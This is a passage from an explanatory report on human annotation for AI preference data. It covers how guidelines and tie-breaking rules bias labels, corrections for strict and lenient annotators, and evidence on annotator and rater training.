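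### How instructions can bias the labels

Instructions can prevent disagreement, but they can also create systematic errors. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that some biases attributed to crowdworkers come from the instructions dataset creators write. For example, if the better response in every worked example is also the shorter one, annotators may conclude that short responses are better. A careful set of examples would include some pairs in which the longer response is better.

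Tie-breaking rules can have the same effect. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter response if they consider two responses tied. Suppose that 20% of pairs are tied and that length is unrelated to quality in the rest. If everyone follows the rule, the labels on tied pairs agree perfectly, and the shorter response wins 60% of all pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in its favour. The rule may be a sensible way to counter the usual preference for long answers, but the team should know that it is also training the model to be brief.

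Instructions can also influence what annotators notice. NVIDIA asked annotators to check whether responses to coding tasks had enough comments to make the code readable. Words about length or detail appeared in 38.0% of their reasons for preferring a response to a coding task, compared with 31.3% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instructions caused the difference, though coding tasks might draw attention to detail anyway.

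*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each label is based on. Most projects lose this link. If a rule turns out to be biased, the team can use the record to find the affected labels without checking the whole dataset. This is particularly useful when guidelines change during a project, as they did for InstructGPT.

### Should developers impose criteria?

Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive annotation, which applies one view spelled out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe. They warn against collecting labels without choosing between the two, because the resulting data neither represent people's views nor apply a consistent policy. Anthropic-HH arguably has this problem, since it relied on annotators' own intuitions but usually recorded only one person's choice for each pair of responses.

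Prescriptive annotation is easiest to justify when a developer needs a model to behave in a particular way. If annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the written guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the team can correct both problems. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the values behind the labels, which would otherwise depend on who did the labeling.

The objection to written criteria is that they let a few people decide what counts as good, perhaps without consulting those the decision affects. High agreement can then hide real differences. Suppose 60% of people would rather get a quick answer and 40% a clarifying question. Two randomly chosen annotators who follow their own preferences will agree 52% of the time. If the guidelines require a quick answer and everyone complies, agreement rises to 100%, and the labels no longer show that 40% would rather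 get a clarifying question. A team can keep a record of such differences by collecting some judgments without guidelines before it imposes a rule.

Descriptive annotation preserves these differences, but it is expensive because capturing a representative range of opinion on a single item can take dozens or even hundreds of people. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected labels from 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts. Unusual opinions are also hard to tell from mistakes.

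Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right approach depends on the role annotators are meant to play. They may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about something, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. Evidence can concern either facts or a community's views, which require different methods:

| Role of annotators | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels |
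|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Is this true, given what you know? | See whether annotators agree |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't require agreement |
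| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Don't require agreement |

Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. If annotators represent the public, for example, it makes no sense to remove those who disagree with the designers. The InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model with their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. But they also told annotators to check whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that such an instruction leaves people unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. This confusion could explain some of the low agreement in preference data, though Coyne doesn't test that and calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators.

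Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. Designers can reasonably decide matters of style themselves, but questions about drug dosage need people with medical knowledge. Whether a word is offensive depends on what the community thinks. For political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won a disputed election, Coyne favours giving a representative group real authority, even where the facts are clear.

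On this view, the developer of the e-book assistant can decide whether it should answer or ask first. It is harder to decide how an AI should present its limits to someone in distress, because reasonable experts disagree and no independent fact settles the question. By Coyne's argument, the designers or a representative group would make that decision, rather than it being set by the average of three psychiatrists' scores.

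A representative group can help set the criteria without labeling every pair. In Collective Constitutional AI, the source of Buyl and colleagues' 21 principles, members of the public help choose the principles and an AI model applies them. Human annotators could apply them too, following an order of priority set by the public instead of the company.

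## Adjusting for strict and lenient annotators

Suppose a user asks how to keep cool in a heatwave and gets two responses. Both give weak advice, but response A is slightly better worded. One annotator calls both responses unacceptable, and another picks A as slightly better. The annotators care about the same things and see the same quality in each response, but they differ in how bad a response has to be before they reject it.

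When annotators differ in strictness, a team can ask questions whose answers don't depend on it, or measure how strict each annotator is and correct for it. Ranking the criteria won't resolve the difference, because the annotators already agree on the criteria.

### Where each annotator draws the line

King, Murray and colleagues use age to illustrate the problem in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). If a survey asks people whether they are young adults, middle-aged or elderly, their answers depend on both their age and where they draw the lines between categories. A 45-year-old might count as elderly in a country with low life expectancy and as middle-aged elsewhere.

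These lines are called cut points. Annotator *a* gives a response label *k* if its perceived quality *q* falls between two of that person's cut points:

$$c_{a,k-1} < q \le c_{a,k}$$

On a scale with the labels "unacceptable", "acceptable" and "excellent", a lenient annotator might have cut points at −1 and 2, and a strict one at 2 and 4. If both perceive a quality of 0.5, the lenient annotator answers "acceptable" and the strict one "unacceptable".

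Labels on shared items show how far apart annotators' cut points are, even though nobody can observe quality or cut points directly. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 responses, all of about equal quality. One rejects 80 and the other rejects 50. If random variation in their perceptions follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, the first annotator's cut point is ln(80/20), or 1.39, above the quality of the responses. The second annotator's is at that quality, since ln(50/50) is 0. The cut points are therefore 1.39 apart, however good the responses are. When quality varies, software estimates the qualities and the cut points together.

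When annotators judge different responses, one who gives lower scores may be stricter or may have received worse responses. A similar problem arises in HelpSteer3-Preference, where annotators from Scale AI mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while those from Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar responses. Since the two companies labelled different parts of the dataset, we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

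Annotators can judge different items, as long as overlaps connect them. If Ana shares items with Ben, and Ben shares others with Carla, the team can compare Ana's strictness with Carla's. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a hate speech dataset of 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 people. The dataset's scale depends on 70 shared comments with more than 200 annotations each.

### Why strictness cancels in a forced choice

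Suppose annotator *a* marks every response down by the same amount, *s*<sub>*a*</sub>. When the annotator compares two responses, this amount disappears:

$$(r_A - s_a) - (r_B - s_a) = r_A - r_B$$

It doesn't disappear when the annotator judges each response separately. The table shows what happens if A has a quality of 0.5 and B a quality of 0, and the annotators accept responses above −1 and 2 respectively. It assumes logistic variation and independent verdicts on the two responses:

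| | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in a forced choice | 62% | 62% |
| Accepts A | 82% | 18% |
| Accepts B | 73% | 12% |
| Rejects both | 5% | 72% |

A reject-both option therefore reveals differences in strictness that a forced choice would hide. This fits what Yeh and colleagues found when they gave annotators four options. The cases they attributed to different thresholds usually had one or two preferences for a particular response and at least one "both are good" or "both are bad" label.

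The rules for using the new answers can make strictness matter more. HelpSteer3-Preference dropped a pair if even one annotator called both responses invalid. With three lenient annotators like the one in the table, this rule would drop a pair 14% of the time. Replacing one of them with the strict annotator would raise the figure to 75%. Requiring two such votes instead of one would lower that figure to about 7%.

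Comparisons don't remove every difference between annotators, because annotators also differ in how much better a response must be to win. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts' average scores for paintings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one expert used the extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. When they compared paintings in pairs, their rankings were closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 instead of 0.71 to 0.87. But some experts never called a tie, while others called one in up to 25.7% of comparisons.

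### Describing the points on the scale

Describing what each score means may not be enough to align annotators' cut points. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) analysed ratings that 15 trained people had given to news summaries for an OpenAI study. The seven-point scales came with descriptions of the lowest, middle and highest scores, yet three of the raters were mostly stricter than the rest and three were consistently more lenient.

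The descriptions could be read strictly or leniently. A summary deserved a 4 for coherence if its mistakes made it "a bit hard to understand", and annotators may disagree about what counts as "a bit". Worked and borderline examples might leave less to interpretation, but the study didn't test them.

Annotators also differ in strictness when they mark specific errors instead of giving scores. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations as minor or major. Some were harsher than others, apparently because they classed as major the same kinds of error that others classed as minor.

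### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues developed a way to correct for different cut points using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents then answered the same question about the five people in the vignettes, who all lacked clean drinking water. One supported an opposition candidate who was likely to win, and another couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

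In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Adjusting the answers with the vignettes reversed this ranking. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the vignette character who suffered in silence.

A team could use fixed example responses in the same way. Suppose two annotators rate three anchors and one new response from 1 to 5:

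| | Poor anchor | Middling anchor | Good anchor | New response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict annotator | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The lenient annotator gave the new response a higher score than the strict annotator did, but rated it level with the middling anchor. The strict annotator rated it between the middling anchor and the good one. Three anchors give seven positions, from below the poor anchor (1) to above the good one (7). The new response is at position 4 for the lenient annotator and 5 for the strict one, which reverses the order of their raw scores.

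The method assumes that annotators apply the same standards to the anchors as to ordinary responses. This would not hold if an annotator recognised the anchors and rated them more carefully, so it makes sense to mix them into the normal work. The method also assumes that all annotators perceive the anchors in the same way, which would not hold if only some of them noticed a factual error in an anchor. Ratings of an anchor about recipes may also be a poor guide to how strictly someone judges medical advice.

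King and colleagues tested the method on survey respondents, so its benefit for preference data is uncertain. They also tried asking people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation, but this worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind. A cheaper version has only a sample of people rate the vignettes and predicts everyone else's cut points from characteristics such as country. It can correct for differences between groups, but correcting for one unusually strict annotator requires that person's own ratings of the vignettes.

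### Best-worst choices

Another option is to avoid scores. In a best-worst task, an annotator sees several responses, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If an annotator picks A as the best of four and D as the worst, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, all but the order of B and C. A constant level of strictness doesn't affect these choices, just as it doesn't affect a forced choice between two responses.

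Choosing the best and worst of four responses settles five comparisons, while reading them as two separate pairs would settle only two. But the five aren't independent, since misjudging one response could make three of them wrong. Annotators also have to keep all four responses in mind, a load the HelpSteer2 team chose to avoid. Best-worst choices therefore suit short responses better than long ones.

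The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings, which suggests that best-worst choices could help too, but that study didn't include such choices. Best-worst choices, like other comparisons, also don't show whether the best response is acceptable.

### Rescaling each annotator's scores

If a team has already collected ratings, it can put each annotator's scores on a common scale. The usual method converts a score *x* into a z-score, where μ<sub>*a*</sub> is the annotator's average score and σ<sub>*a*</sub> is the standard deviation:

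$$z = \frac{x - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

Subtracting the average removes strictness, and dividing by the standard deviation corrects for annotators who spread their scores more widely.

Riley and colleagues tested how much this helps by simulating repeated evaluations from nearly 140,000 ratings. They measured stability by how often a second evaluation preserved the direction of every significant difference the first had found between translation systems. Z-scores made rankings more stable, but the gain was mostly modest when the same person had rated every system's translation of a document. That arrangement alone roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with assigning translations without restriction, because each person's strictness affected all the systems equally. Z-scores helped more without this arrangement or when a few people had done most of the rating.

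Rescaling corrects for differences between annotators, so it can't fix an error that most of them share, and even a stable ranking can be wrong. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), rescaling changed the order of the systems, but a human translation that should have come first still came last.

Rescaling can also do harm if annotators saw items of different quality. Suppose one annotator rates only an old model's responses and gives them an average of 3 out of 5, while another rates only a new model's and gives them an average of 4. Rescaling sets both averages to zero. If the annotators were equally strict, this erases the new model's improvement.

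*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows how a single item can have this effect. If an annotator's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0. Replacing one of the 50s with a 0 raises the other's z-score to 0.39, and replacing it with 100 lowers the other's to −0.39. A translation therefore gets a higher z-score when the same annotator also scores a terrible one.

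Knowles then looked for this effect in WMT, an annual machine translation competition. When annotators scored isolated sentences, almost every batch included every system, and removing the human translations from the data changed the order of the remaining systems in only 4 of 21 rankings. When they scored sentences within whole documents, each batch covered only some of the systems, and the same removal changed the order in 18 of 25 rankings. Many of these changes were swaps between systems too close to tell apart, but the groups of significantly different systems also changed in 12 of the 25 rankings, compared with 1 of the 21.

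Adjusting for the items first can show whether annotators look strict only because of what they saw. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) adjusted each rating by the average rating of the same image. Fewer annotators then had extreme averages, though a few still did.

Knowles suggests having all annotators score a common calibration set and using only those scores to calculate μ<sub>*a*</sub> and σ<sub>*a*</sub>. Suppose a strict annotator averages 45 on the set, with a standard deviation of 20, and a lenient one averages 65, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 60 on another item then becomes 0.75 for the strict annotator and −0.5 for the lenient one. WMT introduced such sets in 2022. Knowles and Lo (2024) found in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* that annotators used the 100-point scale very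 differently even on the same translations. The correction depends on how closely the calibration set matches the rest of the work, since people may adjust their standards to the quality they have been seeing.

### Severity models from educational testing

Exam boards face the same problem when some examiners mark more harshly than others. A common solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It describes how likely a response is to get score *k* instead of the next score down:

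$$\ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho_a - \tau_k$$

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ<sub>*a*</sub> is the annotator's severity, and τ<sub>*k*</sub> is the difficulty of reaching score *k*. Suppose θ is 1, and δ and τ<sub>*k*</sub> are both 0. An annotator deciding between "fair" and "good" will choose "good" 73% of the time if their severity is 0, and 50% of the time if it is 1.

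The model estimates response quality and annotator severity together, so unlike z-scores, it doesn't assume that everyone saw equally good responses. It needs overlapping items to separate quality from severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five annotators per item, with enough overlap to connect all the annotators. Their version gives each annotator separate values of τ<sub>*k*</sub>, so it can also identify people who avoid the ends of the scale.

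When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed the news summaries, T5, a model trained without human feedback, had the highest raw average of any model. After they corrected for rater severity, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and above the summaries written by people. They conclude that lenient or harsh raters had distorted the raw ranking.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Most raters had scored every system's summary of each article they worked on, so a constant level of severity should largely have cancelled out when the researchers compared the systems' averages. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately because they couldn't estimate one model for all the systems. It's unclear whether the corrected scores share a common scale. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

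AI judges differ in severity too. Sachdeva and Boudol placed 33 AI models on the scale that human annotators had set for hate speech. More capable models tended to label a comment hateful only on stronger evidence (a correlation of 0.52). A team that replaces some of its annotators with an AI judge may therefore shift the cut points even if the instructions stay the same.

Severity models assume everyone is judging the same quality. They would treat the psychiatrists who disagreed about whether an AI had made its limits clear as merely lenient or strict. Correcting for severity would bring their scores together and hide their disagreement about what a good response should contain. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, which concerns labels for racism, first groups annotators who share a perspective, then estimates a separate scale for each group and a threshold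 for each annotator.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that severity can also change during a project. A team should therefore repeat some shared items throughout the work instead of measuring severity once at the start.

For pass-or-fail labels, a simple correction is to give each annotator a separate threshold *t* in the acceptability model when training the reward model. A rejection from a strict annotator then lowers the score less than a rejection from a lenient one. The estimated thresholds show how strict each annotator is, but the developer still has to choose a threshold for the finished system, which could reasonably be higher for advice about medicines than for film recommendations.

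## Training annotators

Training tries to bring annotators' judgments closer together before they score responses, whereas a severity model corrects the scores afterwards. For the heatwave question, a trainer could show the lenient and the strict annotator the same weak response, explain why it should count as unacceptable, and have both practise on similar ones.

Training can't give annotators missing context, such as who is travelling to San Diego, and it can't make either of two harmful responses acceptable.

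### The steps of a training protocol

A thorough protocol has six steps, which address different sources of unreliability:

| Step | What happens | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the task | The trainer goes through the guidelines and the meaning of each answer option | Different criteria, misused options |
| 2. Show labelled examples | Annotators study clear and borderline cases, with a reason for each label | Different criteria and thresholds |
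| 3. Practise with feedback | Annotators label new pairs and learn which labels were wrong and why | Beginners' mistakes, overlooked errors |
| 4. Test | Annotators label unseen pairs without help, and those who fail leave or retrain | Inattention, misunderstood instructions |
| 5. Discuss disagreements | Annotators label the same pairs separately, then compare their reasons | Different criteria and thresholds |
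| 6. Retest | Annotators judge comparable pairs at intervals during the project | Drift, a gradual change in someone's standards |

*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, describes the first five steps in a slightly different order. Annotators read a guide to 11 categories of risk and studied three labelled examples for each category: one safe, one unsafe and one borderline. They then labelled 30 items alone, or 15 if they were crowdworkers, and discussed their disagreements. Crowdworkers did this in a shared document, where a moderator replied. Only people who matched the reference labels at least 80% of the time went on to the main labelling task.

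As with gold questions, 15 items are too few to enforce that standard. An annotator who matches the reference labels only 70% of the time in the long run has a 30% chance of passing. Even 30 items spread over 11 categories average fewer than three per category, so an annotator could pass without understanding one of the categories.

Training examples can include other people's mistakes. The annotator training set for *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about policy changes, has 90 pairs of texts, each with two earlier annotators' labels, the final label and a written reason. New annotators can therefore see where people tend to go wrong as well as the right answer.

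A calibration round, the fifth step, can be small. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored the same 10 responses from 0 to 3 and discussed every difference of at least two points. They also looked for systematic differences, such as one rater always scoring low on a particular quality. This second check is important because a slightly strict rater may never differ from a colleague by two points on any response.

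The group also needs to write down what it decides. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators scored five conversations with voice assistants, then met with a moderator to agree on how to read ambiguous parts of the rubric. They left the rubric unchanged and took only informal notes. This may work for a fixed team of three, but an annotator who joined later would have to guess what the others had agreed on.

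### How much practice rounds help

For *RoboJudge* (2026), annotators scored AI-generated robot videos from 1 to 5 in four practice rounds, each drawing on 100 videos. After each round, reviewers checked the scores against the rubric and gave feedback. Exact agreement rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%. Annotators still gave different scores almost half the time after the fourth round. Scores picked at random would match exactly 20% of the time and fall within one point 52% of the time. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from getting used to the task.

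Agreement between annotators can fall during training before it improves. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators labelled psychological defence mechanisms in supportive conversations. They practised on four batches of 10 dialogues and updated their codebook after each. Their agreement (kappa) fell to 0.426 in the second round, after the researchers had simplified the procedure, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. It was 0.639 on the full set of 200 dialogues, so most of the improvement carried over. Both annotators saw suggested labels from the same software, which may have helped them to agree.

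A team that repeats practice rounds until agreement reaches a target will overestimate how well its annotators agree. Suppose two annotators would agree on 70% of pairs in the long run, and each round has 30 pairs. They have a 16% chance of reaching 80% agreement in any one round, but a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) avoided this by not repeating rounds to reach a target. It reported the results after a single recalibration, even though raw agreement on the most disputed criterion had risen only from 65.0% to 74.2%, with a kappa of 0.306.

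Agreement measured on the practice items is even less informative. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainees labelled 34 messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, saw the reference labels, and revised their answers. Their average kappa with the reference rose from 0.494 to 0.884. The researchers warn that the 0.884 measures how trainees responded to the reference, not how well they would agree with it independently. A fair test of training needs items that the trainees haven't discussed or seen answers to.

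### Training people to fit the algorithm

A learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn their values into choices. Training usually aims to make annotators apply a guideline, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to follow the assumed rule without changing what those people valued.

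Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move normally lost a point, a coin earned a point, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. Everyone learned these values first, so the researchers knew how many points a good drive earned and could study only how people turned their knowledge of the values into preferences.

They considered two main rules. Under the first, called partial return, people prefer the clip that collects more points. Under the second, called regret, they prefer the clip with better decisions. Regret is the amount by which the driver's moves reduced the best total score still possible:

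$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}})$$

Here *R* is the number of points collected in the clip, and *V* is the best score obtainable from a given square onwards. Suppose the destination is five moves away, so *V*<sub>start</sub> is 50 − 5, or 45. Path A drives three squares in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last one, while path B drives three squares towards the destination:

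| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best score from the final square | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred under partial return | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being preferred under regret | 1% | 99% |

The chances follow the same logistic formula as in the Bradley-Terry model. If people choose B for its better driving, but the algorithm assumes they only count points, it may infer that they dislike coins.

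The researchers tried three ways of influencing how people judged clips. One group saw each clip's partial return or regret. Another learned to calculate one of the two quantities, studied a worked example and practised with feedback before judging 50 pairs. For the third group, the researchers changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

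Each intervention had its own control group. The last column of the table shows whether the algorithm then learned point values that led to near-optimal driving more often:

| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention / control) | Did choices fit the rule better? | Did the algorithm learn better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
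| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

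Displaying the quantity worked, but it isn't practical because it requires knowing people's values in advance. Training worked for both rules when people judged the task they had trained on. It also lengthened sessions from about 15 to 30 minutes, judging by the payments.

Participants trained on the driving game and then judged clips from a new task, a spaceship game with different point values. Training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and participants had to learn a second game straight after training. Those trained in regret also reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. Another possible reason is that the control group already chose largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

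Changing the question is the easiest intervention, but it can have unintended effects. In a further experiment with 10 people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. A driver could then make a poor decision and still end up with better prospects by luck. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by prospects. It had no significant effect on whether they did, but it moved their choices significantly closer to regret.

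Several features of the study weaken its conclusions. Each trained group had only 10 people, who judged 50 pairs each, and the tests treated each judgment as a separate data point. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so the p-values may be too low. The researchers also removed 19 of the 49 participants in the main training experiment for inattention or poor understanding of the game: 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

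The results on learning are even less certain, because the researchers judged them by eye from graphs. They conclude that all the training improved the learned values, but training in partial return made them worse in the original task. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the partial return rule, which can leave part of the point values undetermined. In the new task, the algorithm learned better from people trained in regret, but this could easily be chance, because their choices fitted the regret rule no better than the control group's.

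### From driving clips to chatbot responses

Most of this doesn't apply directly to ordinary preference pairs. Partial return and regret differ only when annotators judge a series of decisions. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, most language model training treats a response as one decision, so the two rules hardly differ. Chatbot annotators also have no table of points, so nobody can calculate the regret of a response such as a condolence message and check whether an annotator judged it correctly.

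The distinction between good results and good decisions matters when people judge long conversations or AI agents that work through many steps. Suppose one agent guesses a traveller's dates, happens to be right and books the flight, while another stops to ask. If the form asks only which agent the annotator prefers, some annotators will choose the first for its result and others will choose the second for its decision to ask. The form should specify whether to judge results or decisions, matching the assumption built into the algorithm.

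Because training can fail to carry over to other kinds of task, annotators who will judge code should practise on code. They may also stop applying a rule that takes effort during a long session. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend short tasks, or small chunks of longer ones, to reduce errors from fatigue.

### Frame-of-reference training for job appraisals

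Psychologists have studied rater training for decades, mostly to help managers assess employees. The best-supported method is frame-of-reference training, which teaches all raters the same standard for good and bad performance. A trainer defines each quality to be rated and describes behaviour at different levels of performance. Raters then score an employee in a practice video and compare their scores, and the trainer explains why the employee deserved a particular score.

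An older approach, error training, warned raters about common errors such as leniency and halo (letting one overall impression influence every score). Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. For preference data, this suggests that warning annotators about long responses may help less than showing them what a good response looks like.

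Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, did a meta-analysis of four kinds of training, one of which teaches raters to observe closely and take notes. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019) cites that analysis for this training's effect sizes, which are 0.77 standard deviations for the accuracy of ratings and 0.49 for the accuracy of observations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.77 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 78% of untrained ones. Few studies have tested this kind of training, so the figures are uncertain.

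*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a later meta-analysis covering more than four times as many studies, found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, but not equally on every measure. One of the largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater's scores for different people rise and fall with the correct scores. A rater who is always one point too strict can still do well on it. That gain is encouraging for preference pairs, where annotators only need to put responses in the right order.

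Practice seems to be an essential part of training. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the components of the frame-of-reference method, found that repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, especially when they also received feedback. Explaining what to look for made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate. A team that only sends annotators a document and a video may therefore get ratings that are more consistent but no more accurate.

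Training raters can improve accuracy more than adding raters. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues (2013) compared teams of different sizes that rated job candidates' presentations. Training had a stronger effect on accuracy than team size or the raters' professional background, although larger teams usually helped too.

### What training does for essay raters and medical examiners

Training could make each rater more consistent, make raters more alike, or both. Research on essay marking separates these effects. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 raters of English placement essays at UCLA, half of them experienced. The raters scored overlapping selections from 60 essays before and after training. The study used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate each rater's severity and consistency.

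Before training, the inexperienced raters were stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed this gap and made most raters more self-consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Training therefore improved each rater's consistency more than it reduced differences between raters.

Eckes cites several studies in which such differences in strictness remained after training, and one in which they persisted in groups of raters for three years. Statistical correction complements training here, because it works best when an annotator's strictness is steady.

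Results from medical education are mixed. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (2024), reliability between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. The study had no untrained comparison group, and reliability started so low that it had a lot of room to improve.

Randomised trials have been less consistent:

- Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, of surgical skill assessments, found no significant effect among 47 surgeons who watched trainees suture and tie knots.
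- Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, trained physical therapists who had never used this kind of exam. After two 90-minute online sessions, they matched the correct scores better than colleagues who had studied the rubric alone. The trial had 36 participants in total.

One explanation is that experienced surgeons already know what a good knot looks like, while the therapists were new to their task. Small trials can also miss real effects. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (2020) describes a comparison among 44 surgeons in which accuracy was 88% with a longer course and 80% with a shorter one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it would be worth having if it were real.

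Training can also change how strictly people score without making them more accurate. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026) describes a study in which some of the 21 physicians took a 90-minute workshop before scoring medical students. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy, but the physicians who took it were stricter. In preference data, a similar shift could lead annotators to answer "both bad" more often without making those answers more accurate.

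### Learning the trainer's opinion

The main objection to training is that it can produce agreement by teaching annotators to repeat the trainer's opinions. Suppose that in 85% of pairs, an untrained annotator picks the response most users would prefer, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 74.5% of pairs. Their trainer likes detailed answers more than users do and picks the users' favourite in only 80% of pairs. If training makes everyone copy the trainer perfectly, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy falls from 85% to 80%.

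Majority voting increases the accuracy lost when annotators learn to copy their trainer. A majority vote among three untrained annotators would be right 93.9% of the time, but a vote among three annotators who copy the trainer exactly would still be right only 80% of the time.

Something like this may have happened to a UCLA team that classified violence on television, a case retold by Kraus and Kroll. The team worked hard to achieve high agreement, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights. The labels were reliable, but few viewers would have recognised them as a description of violence.

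The evidence from job appraisals doesn't fully resolve the objection, because those studies usually measure accuracy against target scores set by experts, and the trainer teaches from the same kind of scores. A rater can therefore become more "accurate" by adopting the experts' opinions, even if those opinions are wrong.

A team can investigate by measuring three kinds of agreement before and after training. The first is among the annotators themselves. The second is with the trainer, on held-out pairs that played no part in the training. The third is with outside judges who have had no contact with the trainer:

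| Among annotators | With the trainer on held-out pairs | With outside judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | No change | The annotators have settled on a habit of their own |
| Rises | Rises | No change or falls | They have learned the trainer's opinion |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | They judge better |

Held-out pairs show whether annotators learned a general lesson or only memorised answers, but they can't show whether the lesson was right. Outside judges are needed to check that, and they should be specialists for factual questions and ordinary users for questions of taste. Planted errors also work for factual questions, since whether a date is wrong doesn't depend on the trainer's opinion. The held-out set needs to be fairly large, because with 30 pairs, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a very large change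 would be detectable.

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* illustrates why agreement between annotators isn't enough. After training, two annotators took a blind test of 30 pairs. They agreed with each other more than before in applying the new, strict codebook, but agreed poorly with reference labels from an earlier, looser procedure. This was partly by design, because the two standards conflicted on 16 of the 30 pairs. The researchers note that calibration made the annotators converge on the strict standard but didn't show that it was the right one.

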